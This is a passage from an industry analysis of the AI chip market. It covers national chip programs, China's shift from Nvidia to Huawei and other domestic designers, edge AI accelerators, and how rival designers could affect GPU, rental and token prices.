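FuriosaAI, another Korean chip designer, has a stronger reference customer in the electronics group LG, which in 2025 approved its RNGD chip for running LG's own language models after about seven months of tests. FuriosaAI also turned down an $800 million takeover offer from Meta that year. LG's approval shows that the chip works for a demanding buyer, but it does not show that public money led to the sale. Rebellions plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027, and its accounts should then show how much it sells to customers other than its shareholders and the state.

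European support has mostly paid for development. In 2025 the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, awarded the Dutch startup Axelera up to €61.6 million to develop Titania, a chip for data centers. Axelera sells its earlier chips commercially, but they are for equipment outside data centers. The French company SiPearl received EU support for Rhea1, a general-purpose processor intended for part of the JUPITER supercomputer. JUPITER's main section was running on Nvidia chips before Rhea1 was ready.

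In November 2025 the British government promised to act as first customer for the country's AI chip startups and to spend up to £100 million on chips that met a set standard. This rewards a working product, which a research grant may not. But £100 million is about $130 million, which would cover only about a quarter of the cost of a chip that takes $500 million to develop, and several companies may have to share it.

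Japan puts far more public money into chip manufacturing, through Rapidus, than into accelerator design. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, has designed accelerators called MN-Core for about a decade and uses them in its own supercomputers, but has not become a large supplier to others. Japan's larger public projects rely on Nvidia. The successor to the national supercomputer Fugaku will combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia GPUs, and Noetra, which Nvidia calls Japan's national AI company, plans to build its data center on an Nvidia design.

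India has focused on making compute cheap for its researchers and startups. By late 2025 its national AI program included about 38,000 accelerators, mostly Nvidia's, which local cloud companies rent out at subsidized rates. Indian institutions are working on domestic processors, but none sells a data center accelerator in volume. The subsidy has helped Indian cloud companies and Nvidia more than Indian chip designers.

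### China

China is the only country where policy has taken a large part of the market from Nvidia. The US government bars the sale of Nvidia's best chips there. The Chinese government promotes domestic chips and requires companies to seek approval to import the Nvidia chips that the US allows. Chinese chip designers therefore gained customers who would otherwise have had little reason to leave CUDA.

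The change shows in the number of chips shipped. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) gives figures for 2025, and The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) has data from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026:

| Designer | Chips shipped in 2025 | Share in 2025 (%) | Share in first half of 2026 (%) |
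|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55 | 34 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20 | 28 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7 | 7 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 2 | 3 |

On these figures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for chip design in China fell from about 3,500 to a little over 2,000. Cambricon, founded in 2016, the same year as Groq and Graphcore, shipped about 100,000 chips in six months. The investment bank Bernstein puts Cambricon's share of the 2025 market at about 4 percent by value, or some $800 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. That is nearly as much as Cerebras expects to sell in 2026.

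Nvidia's 34 percent is hard to reconcile with the company's own accounts. IDC counts 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in six months. Yet Nvidia said that H200s sold to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter to July, or under $900 million. At $25,000 each, that would be fewer than 36,000 chips. IDC didn't specify which products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones.

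Prices offer a partial explanation. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia and Huawei each took in about $8.2 billion in China in 2025. Divided by the shipments in the table, that is about $3,700 per Nvidia chip and $10,000 per Huawei chip. Top Nvidia accelerators cost many times $3,700, so the count probably includes many cheaper cards, and Nvidia's share of China's compute may be well below its share of chips. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says Huawei now outsells Nvidia in China. The difference in price per chip could also explain that claim.

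The research firm TrendForce expects domestic designers to supply nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chips in 2026 as a whole, up from 45 percent, and their shipments to rise by a little over 83 percent. If both forecasts are right, China's total supply of high-end chips would fall by about 8 percent (1.83 × 45 ÷ 90 = 0.915), and Chinese designers would be gaining share partly because their customers have fewer chips to buy. But IDC, which counts a wider range of products, expects total shipments to grow 19 percent.

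#### Huawei's chips and their limits

Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That is more than 12 times Cerebras's forecast, but Nvidia's data center business takes in that much in about ten days. Huawei's orders come from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, commercial customers that are buying in volume.

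Policy also helped Huawei with software. Huawei and DeepSeek both needed an alternative to American chips, and DeepSeek gave Huawei's engineers early access to its V4 model but gave none to Nvidia or AMD. Huawei's systems could run V4 on release day, and Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds offered it within hours.

Huawei's chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT, which Huawei designed for training and decode and scheduled for the end of 2026, has a planned 144 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth (RCR Wireless, *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, 2025). Nvidia's Rubin has twice the memory and more than five times the bandwidth. When running DeepSeek V4 Pro for one user, memory bandwidth would limit decode to about 160 tokens per second on the 950DT, compared with 900 on Rubin.

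Huawei plans a new chip each year. If the Ascend 960 doubles the 950DT's memory speed and the 970 adds another 50 percent, the 970 will reach about 12 terabytes per second at the end of 2028. Nvidia's Rubin already has nearly twice that speed. Huawei tries to make up the difference by linking many chips into one system, which works but uses more chips and power for the same job.

Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to meet demand, and the price of the Ascend 950PR, its main inference chip, has reportedly risen by about 20 percent. It aims to make about 750,000 of them in 2026. Huawei has announced a peak of 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for the chip, so the year's output would equal about 380,000 H100s. Nvidia shipped that much compute every 12 days at the end of 2025. SMIC makes the 950PR without EUV machines and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC. It wants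 to raise its advanced capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month.

#### Would Chinese buyers go back to Nvidia?

Repeat orders from Alibaba or Tencent are weaker evidence of quality than they would be in an open market, because these companies can't freely choose Nvidia. Bernstein's forecasts give an idea of how much the restrictions matter. If China receives no H200s, Bernstein expects Nvidia's share in 2026 to fall to 8 percent and Huawei's to reach 55 to 60 percent. If H200s are available, it expects 30 to 35 percent for Nvidia and 45 to 48 percent for Huawei.

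On this estimate, Huawei would lose only about 10 percentage points if H200s returned, so it no longer depends entirely on Nvidia's absence. But the H200 is an older chip, and Huawei would face a much harder test if buyers could choose freely between its Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Rubin. Chinese companies might still keep Huawei as a second supplier, because Washington or Beijing could close the market to Nvidia again.

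China could also end up with a new dominant designer. A Huawei share of 57 percent would by itself contribute about 3,250 points to the concentration index, nearly as much as the index's total for 2025.

### Diversification or separate blocs

Huawei's growth has so far done little for buyers outside China. Xu says Huawei has no plans for large exports because it can't meet demand at home, although a few countries with urgent needs may get small quantities. Malaysia has tried to work with both American and Chinese suppliers, according to Tech Policy Press, but most countries can't yet order Huawei chips in large numbers.

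A single index for the world can hide this. Suppose 90 percent of the world's compute sales are in a bloc where Nvidia has 70 percent of sales and six rivals have 5 percent each. The other 10 percent are in a bloc where Huawei has 60 percent and four rivals have 10 percent each.

| Market | Largest designer's share (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Larger bloc | Nvidia, 70 | 5,050 |
| Smaller bloc | Huawei, 60 | 4,000 |
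| World | Nvidia, 63 | About 4,130 |

The concentration index is much lower for the world than for the larger bloc, but buyers in that bloc have no more choice than before. They would benefit only if Huawei exported chips in volume.

Outside China, government demand mostly adds to Nvidia's sales, though it also spreads ownership of the machines. Nvidia expects its specialist cloud partners, including regional ones, to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. That gives some countries more control over who uses their machines, but the machines still come from the same designer and mostly the same factories. China has built a partly separate supply chain, but its chips are weaker and scarcer. Few other countries have a home market large enough to try this.

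Smaller countries could still use their purchases to make switching easier. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which governments diversify their suppliers and write portability into technical standards and procurement rules. A ministry could, for example, ask bidders to run a given model at a given speed and price per token, rather than ask for a number of Nvidia GPUs. Cerebras, d-Matrix or Rebellions could then bid without first persuading the ministry to run an unfamiliar machine. Such a tender would cost much less than a national chip program, and startups would have to win it on price and performance.

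## AI chips outside the data center

AI models also run on cameras, cars, robots, phones and laptops, a practice the industry calls edge AI or local inference. Nvidia is much weaker in these devices than in data centers. Apple designs the chips for its own phones, Qualcomm supplies many other phone makers, and startups sell accelerators for cameras and industrial machines. If small models on these devices did much of the world's inference, ownership of compute would spread widely, because anyone who buys a phone owns its chip.

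### Why devices are a different market

Nvidia's H200 draws up to 700 watts, which would empty a phone battery in little more than a minute. The DX-M1, a chip that the South Korean startup DeepX sells for robots and factory computers, performs up to 25 trillion operations per second on 1 to 5 watts, according to *딥엑스, 국내 NPU 기업 최초 '200만불 수출의 탑' 수상* (Kwon, 2026). Most devices also have only a few gigabytes of memory, which is enough for a small model that spots people in video but far too little for a frontier language model.

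Low prices make it hard to recover the cost of developing a chip. If a company spends $100 million to develop a camera chip and earns $25 on each one, it has to sell 4 million to break even. A data center chip that costs $500 million to develop and earns $15,000 per unit would break even at about 33,000 units.

Each product also needs its own engineering. The Israeli startup Hailo (2026) lists security cameras, shop checkouts, X-ray bag scanners and a robot lawn mower among the products that use its chips. These have different sensors and software, so a sale to the lawn mower's maker does little to win over a checkout company. ZDNet Korea's *딥엑스, 양산 7개월 만에 8개국·27건 구매 주문 확보* (2026) reports that customers usually take 9 to 18 months to go from a first trial to mass production. DeepX ran trials with 350 companies before its chip went on sale. By mid-October 2026 it had 88 orders worth about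 $13.3 million, an average of about $150,000 each. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is worth about 130,000 times as much as the average DeepX order.

Startups have one advantage here that they lack in data centers. A camera maker can port a single model to a new chip and sell the same camera for years, so it matters less that new models run best on CUDA.

### Who supplies the chips

Phones account for most of the volume of AI chips outside the data center. Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, all with chips of its own design. Qualcomm also sells to carmakers, and reported just over $1 billion in automotive revenue for the quarter to September 2025. Nvidia reported $592 million for nearly the same quarter.

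Nvidia's "Edge Computing" revenue is much larger, at $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, but most of it probably doesn't come from cameras, cars or robots, because the category also includes PCs, game consoles, workstations and mobile network base stations. A year earlier, when Nvidia still reported these businesses separately, they would have totaled $5.8 billion. Of that, $4.3 billion came from gaming and AI PCs, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*, and $760 million from professional graphics. Cars brought in about a tenth of the total. If that share hasn't changed, they accounted for roughly $840 million in the latest quarter.

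The category grew 42 percent in a year. Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026) attributes the growth to workstations with Blackwell chips and to physical AI, the industry's term for AI in robots, vehicles and other machines. Nvidia's main products for these machines are Jetson computers for robots and DRIVE computers for cars.

Hailo was one of the best-known startups in this market, and its technology worked well enough to reach commercial products. It raised more than $350 million and was once worth over $1 billion, but in July 2026 Microchip Technology agreed to buy it for a small sum, according to Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026). Globes' earlier *US chipmaker in advanced talks to buy Hailo* (2026) puts the price in the tens of millions and attributes Hailo's decline to slow adoption and the cost of developing each new generation of chips.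 Hailo didn't need to beat Nvidia's data center GPUs, so its failure suggests that low revenue can ruin a chip startup even where Nvidia is weak.

DeepX has attracted far more money than its sales so far justify. Its valuation reached $2.2 billion in August, four times the previous figure, according to *DeepX hits $2.2bn on chips that run AI outside the data centre* (Dina, 2026). Its exports in the year to June were $2.33 million, six times the previous year's. That figure excludes sales in South Korea, and the orders it has received since then are larger. DeepX was aiming for about $40 million of revenue in 2026, including $25 million from products, according to The Korea Herald's *DeepX touts low-power AI chip to challenge Nvidia*. The company also claims that its DX-M1 chip is 20 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's Jetson Orin on comparable work and costs a tenth as much, but the Orin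 is no longer Nvidia's newest robot computer.

Two other startups are moving towards bigger chips. SiMa.ai raised $150 million at a valuation of about $1.45 billion, according to Business Standard's *Physical AI firm SiMa.ai raises $150 mn in Series C*. Its current chip performs 50 trillion operations per second, and the company plans for its next chip to perform 1,000 trillion, about half the peak of an H100. SiMa.ai says its revenue grew fourfold from 2024 to 2025 but doesn't give the amounts.

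The Dutch company Axelera began with chips for cameras, robots and drones. IO+'s *Axelera AI in talks to raise $400 million more* (2026) reports that Axelera has more than 600 customers and its newer Europa chip performs 629 trillion operations per second. According to *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* (Dina, 2026), the company has raised over $450 million since 2021, including debt and grants, and is also seeking hundreds of millions of dollars in EU grants. Europa is aimed at language models and agents, and Dell and Supermicro support it, according to *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026). A data center chip can bring in more money per sale, but it puts Axelera in more direct competition with Nvidia.

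### A phone chip and a data center chip

Apple's A18 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 16 Pro, looks surprisingly competitive with Nvidia's H200 on paper. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) gives most of the specifications below. Apple doesn't sell the chip separately, so the table uses an assumed manufacturing cost of $60 for the processor and its memory, and a price of $25,000 for the H200.

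| | A18 Pro | H200 | Phone chips per H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 35 trillion | About 1,980 trillion | 57 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 8 | 141 | 18 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 60 | 4,800 | 80 |
| Power (watts) | 12 | 700 | 58 |
| Price or cost | $60 | $25,000 | 417 |

Eighty phone chips would match or beat the H200 in arithmetic, memory and bandwidth. They would draw 960 watts and cost $4,800. But much of the price difference is Nvidia's profit. At a gross margin of 75 percent, an H200 costs about $6,250 to make.

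Those 80 chips still couldn't replace an H200 for a frontier model, mainly because the links between phones are slow. If each phone can spare half its memory, it takes 200 phones to hold the 800 gigabytes of weights in DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each phone would store a few layers, or part of one, and pass its results to the next over Wi-Fi. At 5 milliseconds per step, the 200 steps would take one second per token. Reading the 24.5 gigabytes of weights that each token uses would add 0.4 seconds, since the phones work one after another.

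An answer of 444 tokens, the median in AgentX, would therefore take about ten minutes. Six H200s are just enough to hold the same weights, and their memory bandwidth would allow about 196 tokens per second, so the whole answer would take a little over two seconds. Splitting each layer across all the phones, as operators do with GPUs, would mean exchanging results many times per token over the same slow links. The chain also needs every phone to be available, and if each is available 99 percent of the time, all 200 are available together only 13 percent of the time. Training would be even harder, because the chips would have to exchange far more data.

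The world's phones have a lot of computing power in total, but nobody can use them as a single machine. If all 200 million iPhones sold in a year had the A18 Pro's peak speed, together they would equal about 3.5 million H100s. That is nearly four-fifths of the computing power that the five main designers of data center chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025. But if each owner ran a model for five minutes a day, the phones would do only as much work as about 12,000 H100s running around the clock.

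Local inference would also do little to spread chip manufacturing among more companies, since TSMC makes both the A18 Pro and the H200. The phone chip has an area of roughly 100 square millimeters, so 57 of them use about seven times as much silicon as one H200. Most of that silicon is used for other work, such as running apps and processing photos, and people would buy it anyway.

### What local models can do

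Small models have improved quickly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token, on about a million chat and reasoning queries. The best local model of 2023 handled 23.2 percent of the queries successfully. The best of 2024 handled 48.7 percent, and the best of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, handled 71.3 percent.

These figures don't mean that a phone could take over 71 percent of ChatGPT's work. GPT-OSS-120B ran on an Apple M4 Max desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than most people's computers have. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a compressed model with 4 billion weights got 38 percent right and took 37 seconds per query. A chat answer counted as a success if another language model judged it at least as good as Qwen3-235B's. Qwen3-235B was a leading open model of 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would set a much higher standard.

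Saad-Falcon and colleagues also give a higher figure, 88.7 percent, which counts a query as answered if any of the local models gets it right. To achieve that rate, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. Some of those successes may also be luck. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, the format of one of the four test sets, at least one of 20 models guessing independently would be right 88 percent of the time.

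Local machines are also much less energy-efficient than a busy data center. Running a model with 8 billion weights, the M4 Max used about 15,000 joules per query. Nvidia's B200 used 548 joules per query when it processed 64 at once, about 28 times less. These figures exclude cooling, but cooling wouldn't close a gap that large. The difference hardly matters to a user who already owns the computer, because a thousand queries on the M4 Max use about 4.2 kilowatt-hours, which cost roughly 70 cents at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

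### Whether devices will reduce demand for data centers

The most favorable evidence comes from a simulation of 80 million queries a day. Saad-Falcon and colleagues sent easier queries to small models on local machines and the rest to a large model in a data center. With software that routed queries correctly 80 percent of the time, the system used 64 percent less energy and cost 59 percent less than sending everything to the large model.

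Most of those savings came from using smaller models, as the researchers acknowledge. A cloud company could run the same models on its own GPUs, with many users per batch, and use even less energy. Local inference also offers privacy, works without a connection and has no fee per token, but it is much less certain that these advantages are enough to draw people away from cheap or free cloud services.

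The queries that are easiest to move out of the data center use the least compute. The coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded for AgentX averaged about 76 million tokens each. If 96 percent of those came from the cache, the chips still had to process about 3 million, as many as in 3,000 short chats of 1,000 tokens. A fairly small number of people running such sessions could use up all the capacity freed by running chats locally.

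Actual use is hard to measure because a model running on a laptop doesn't send requests that a company could count. The indirect evidence gives little sign that devices are replacing data centers. Edge products fell from 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2024 to 7 percent in the quarter to October 2026. This is weak evidence about local inference, since the edge figure includes games and excludes nearly all phones. Apple's choices are stronger evidence. Apple controls both the phone and its chip and has promoted on-device AI for years, yet it also runs Private Cloud Compute, a service for requests that need a larger model. In August, Nvidia announced that this service now uses its GPUs.

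Much edge AI also adds to cloud computing instead of replacing it. A lawn mower that uses AI to avoid hedgehogs, for example, would not otherwise send its video to a frontier model. Nvidia also has a stake in local inference because it makes chips for Windows PCs and software that helps popular open models run on them.

Better devices are coming, but slowly. DeepX's next chip, the DX-M2, is supposed to run models with 20 billion to 100 billion weights at 10 to 30 tokens per second on about 5 watts, according to *ИИ-ускоритель от DeepX обещает запускать модели на 100 млрд параметров* (2026). That speed is plausible for models that use only some of their weights for each token. With 150 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and half a byte per weight, the chip could generate at most 15 tokens per second with a model that uses 20 billion weights per token, and 30 with one that uses 10 billion.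 But a model with 100 billion weights would need 50 gigabytes of memory, about six times as much as an iPhone 16 Pro has, and memory is in short supply. DeepX expects its first working chips in March 2027 and full mass production in 2028, according to *Korean NPU maker DEEPX's new chip wins CES Innovation Award* (Nam, 2026).

Local models will probably take over many short, private or simple requests by the end of the decade, which would also put those requests out of reach of rules that rely on data center chips. Demand for data centers would fall sharply only if agents also ran locally. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the M4 Max could run one agent model, MiniMax-M2.5, nearly as accurately as a server with eight H100s. On a set of programming and other command-line tasks, the M4 Max scored 37.5 percent and the server 39.7 percent, but the M4 Max took 11 times as long. The server costs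 dozens of times as much, so a patient user might accept the wait. If developers start running their everyday coding agents this way, the case that local inference can replace data centers will become much stronger.

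## What rivals would do to the price of compute

As long as most AI work stays in data centers, competition among chip designers matters to users mainly through the price of compute. Compute is priced by the chip, the server, the rental hour and the token, and these prices don't always move together. In 2026 the rent for some GPUs more than doubled, while the average price companies paid for a token fell by about 40 percent.

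### Four prices

Nvidia does not publish a price list for its data center chips. Mint puts the price of a high-end chip at about $30,000. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that a B200, an early chip of the Blackwell generation, would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

Few customers buy a bare chip, though. Epoch AI collects estimates of $2.6 million to $3.5 million for a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that companies that build servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle have warned of price increases, in many cases of more than 15 percent, starting with systems shipped in early 2027.

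Memory prices caused the increase. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026), contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by at least 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts expected another 58 to 63 percent in the second. Together those increases would triple the price.

The rent for an hour on a GPU rose much faster than server prices. The first column of figures below comes from the price tracker Ornn, by way of Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The other two are the list prices of the cloud company Nebius, from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*:

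| Chip | Rise in rent, January to October 2026 (%) | Nebius price per hour until October | Nebius price per hour from October 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 35 | $3.85 | $4.50 |
| H200 | 160 | $4.50 | $5.40 |
| B200 | 120 | $7.15 | $8.50 |
| B300 | Not given | $7.85 | $9.50 |

Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January. Rents in October were 9 to 143 percent higher than they would have been if GPUs lost a sixth of their value each year, as accountants usually assume.

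Some rents began to fall in November, when contract prices for the B300 and GB300 dropped 10 percent, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that SpaceX, which rents out part of its computing capacity, cut its rate for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk replied that only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper and that rents for large, well-connected blocks were still rising. His claim alone is weak evidence because SpaceX profits from high rents, but he was also trying to rent GB300s for SpaceX at the time.

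Token prices are the hardest to follow because every model has its own. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) notes that no single index covers the whole market. The best broad figure comes from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The average price its customers paid per token fell 41 percent between March and September, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026).

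### What a B200 costs to make

Nvidia pays about $6,400 to make a B200, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The last two parts below are rough, because Epoch AI gives only an upper limit for the processor chips:

| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| 192 gigabytes of HBM | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Two processor chips | About $900 |
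| Failed packages, circuit board, power parts and testing | About $1,500 |
| Total | $6,400 |

The processor chips do all the calculation but are among the cheaper parts. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,000. A wafer has room for about 65 chips of this size, and if 60 percent of them work, each good one costs about $440. Failures in packaging are more expensive, because the processors and memory in a package that fails its test are lost. Epoch AI assumes that 5 to 35 percent of packages fail.

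The price depends on the cost and the gross margin:

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

| Gross margin (%) | Price of a chip that costs $6,400 |
|---|---|
| 80 | $32,000 |
| 72 | $22,900 |
| 55 | $14,200 |
| 50 | $12,800 |

If Nvidia's margin fell from 72 to 50 percent, its prices would fall by 44 percent. Nvidia expects a company-wide margin of 72 to 73 percent in its next fiscal year, and AMD's is around 55 percent. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's margin on the B200 chip is about 80 percent, higher than on the complete systems it sells. A fall from 80 to 50 percent would cut the chip's price by 60 percent.

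Nvidia could stay profitable at a 50 percent gross margin. Its reported revenue and margin imply that the products it sold in the quarter to July cost about $24 billion to make. At a 50 percent margin, it would have sold them for about $48 billion. After $8.2 billion in operating expenses, including all its research, it would still have kept about a third of its revenue as operating profit.

The same formula means that when memory costs rise, the price to buyers rises by more than the added cost. To keep a 72 percent margin, Nvidia has to raise its price by $3.57 for every extra dollar of cost. A 15 percent increase on a system priced at $46,000 per GPU is $6,900 per GPU, which about $1,900 of extra cost would be enough to explain.

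### From the chip to an hour of rental

A cloud company also pays for a building, power and staff, so its costs would fall by a smaller percentage than the price of Nvidia's equipment. Huang told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At that ratio, a company that pays $46,000 per GPU for a GB200 system spends about $26,000 more per GPU on everything else.

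The table below spreads the cost of Nvidia's equipment over five years and the rest over 15, with 10 percent interest on both. It assumes that electricity and staff cost $2,000 a year per GPU.

| Cost per GPU-hour | Nvidia's margin at 72% | Nvidia's margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's equipment | $1.39 | $0.78 |
| Building and other equipment | $0.39 | $0.39 |
| Electricity and staff | $0.23 | $0.23 |
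| Total | $2.01 | $1.40 |

A 44 percent cut in Nvidia's prices would thus lower the cost of an hour by about 30 percent. If a fifth of the hours went unsold, the cost per hour sold would fall from $2.51 to $1.75, also about 30 percent.

The expected 15 percent rise in server prices would add about 21 cents an hour. Nebius raised its B200 price by $1.35 in one step, more than twice what customers could gain from the cut in Nvidia's margin. Higher costs can't explain most of the increase in rents; customers were competing for too few GPUs.

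Nebius's $8.50 price is about four times the estimated cost, but its profit is smaller than that suggests because many customers have older contracts at lower prices and a cloud company has expenses that the table leaves out. In the second quarter, Nebius's adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation was 41 percent of revenue.

### Why renters may not get the saving

Suppose there is enough memory and power for only a million new GPUs this year, and customers will pay $5 an hour for each. If each GPU costs the cloud company $2.01 an hour, it keeps $2.99. Now suppose a rival forces Nvidia to cut its prices by 44 percent. There are still only a million GPUs, so customers still pay $5 and the cloud company keeps $3.60, including 61 cents that used to go to Nvidia.

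The memory maker or the foundry could instead take the 61 cents by charging more. Memory makers are already doing this to some extent, and one of them, SK Hynix, now keeps 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit. Nvidia's gross margin was 75 percent in each of the first two quarters of its fiscal year and 74.8 percent in the third. It expects 71 to 72 percent in the fourth because it is honoring orders at old prices while its own costs rise, according to Tom's Hardware. So Nvidia's margin has begun to shrink without any rival forcing its prices down.

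A new designer helps renters if its chips do more work with whatever is scarce, but not much if it simply takes memory or wafers that Nvidia would have used. For example, if a rival needs half as much HBM for the same work and gets a tenth of the supply, total compute rises by 10 percent. If customers keep spending the same amount, rents fall by about 9 percent. So in a shortage, performance per watt or per gigabyte of HBM can matter more than the price of the chip.

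### Has competition already lowered prices?

Nvidia's list prices show little sign of competition. SemiAnalysis once put the gross margin on the H100 above 85 percent and noted that Nvidia kept its pricing power even as cloud companies produced more of their own chips. The margin on the B200 is lower, at about 80 percent. That could be due to rivals, or to the B200 having 2.4 times as much memory, of a newer and more expensive type.

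Epoch AI estimates that the average price of an H100 or H200 fell 17 percent, from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. By then the H100 shortage had eased and Nvidia was selling its newer Blackwell chips, which probably did as much as Nvidia's rivals to bring the price down.

Large customers may get discounts that don't appear in the list price. SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30 percent on its Nvidia chips just because it could have bought TPUs instead. On this view, Nvidia gives the discount as an investment in the customer, which leaves the price and the reported margin unchanged. This is plausible, and AMD's offer of shares to OpenAI works similarly. But Nvidia gets a stake in return that may be worth what it paid, so counting the whole investment as a discount overstates the saving.

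AMD is the clearest case of a rival that charges less than Nvidia. At a 55 percent margin, a chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for 38 percent less than it would at Nvidia's 72 percent. Signal65 found a similar gap in rental prices between AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200. Part of the discount makes up for AMD's weaker software, so the saving per token is often smaller. Google saves even more by using its own TPUs, but it doesn't have to pass the saving on to cloud customers.

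Cerebras hasn't had to cut prices to win customers, and its newer cloud contracts pay better than its older ones. Customers pay extra for speed, but they also have few alternatives. A startup that can sell everything it makes has no reason to undercut Nvidia by much.

Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, avoided the question when an analyst asked whether the company would accept lower margins to defend its share against custom chips. She told investors that demand far exceeded supply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. If so, Nvidia has little reason to cut prices yet, however good the alternatives are.

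### Why tokens became cheaper anyway

Token prices fell while hardware was getting more expensive to rent, so cheaper hardware can't explain the fall. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes it to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Open models can lower the average price of tokens even if no seller changes a price. If a company moves half its tokens from a model that costs $10 per million to one that costs $2, its average price drops from $10 to $6. That is a 40 percent drop, almost as much as the fall in Ramp's data. The price gap is realistic, since Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest open model completes a task for about a fifth of what a closed model of similar ability costs.

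The cost of a token also depends heavily on software and the choice of system. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares several Nvidia systems running DeepSeek V4 Pro at a fast setting, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. A million tokens cost $1.41 on a B300 and $5.92 on a GB200 rack, a fourfold difference between systems of the same generation. By comparison, a cut in Nvidia's margin from 72 to 50 percent would save about 30 percent. AMD's MI355X couldn't reach the required speed.

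The two price trends alone don't prove Phillips's conclusion that AI companies' costs are rising ever further above what they can charge. If a GPU's rent rises 120 percent and the token price falls 41 percent, the company keeps the same margin if the GPU produces 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. Better caching alone can bring gains of that size on agent tasks, as AMD's work on ATOM did. Smaller models help too. Most large AI companies also rent under long contracts, so they don't pay the latest rents on everything.

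The effect on spending is more worrying for chip sellers. After a 41 percent price cut, spending stays level only if customers use 69 percent more tokens. Phillips reports that usage has surged but spending has slowed sharply, most of all at the companies that use AI the most. If that continues, demand for GPUs could weaken even as AI use grows.

Cheaper chips would save most buyers of frontier models little. Ornn estimates that a company running an open model on rented GPUs pays $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if it keeps them fully busy. Cutting that by 30 percent would save at most about 10 cents. OpenAI charges $40 per million for GPT-6.2 Astra, a far more capable model whose price also has to cover its development. Competition between AI labs can lower that price much more than competition between chip designers.

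### Three cases for the next few years

| Case | Chip and server prices | Rents | Suppliers hurt first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortage continues | Rise with memory costs | Stay high | Startups without reserved supplies |
| New factories catch up | Fall, with memory leading | Fall gradually | Memory makers, then startups |
| Demand falls | Fall through discounts | Fall quickly | Cloud companies with large debts |

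**The shortage continues.** Memory makers and owners of working GPUs would gain most. Nvidia would also do well, because it has reserved $390 billion of supply and plans to raise its prices. Startups that need HBM would have to pay more for it or wait, and some could run out of money while customers were still willing to buy. Buyers couldn't avoid the shortage by switching to AMD or custom chips, which use HBM from the same three suppliers.

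If new factories catch up with demand, memory makers would lose profit first. But a company with an 80 percent profit margin could halve its prices and still have a 60 percent margin. Nvidia's multiyear memory contracts might then become a burden, because if they fix the price, rivals that signed later could buy the same memory for less.

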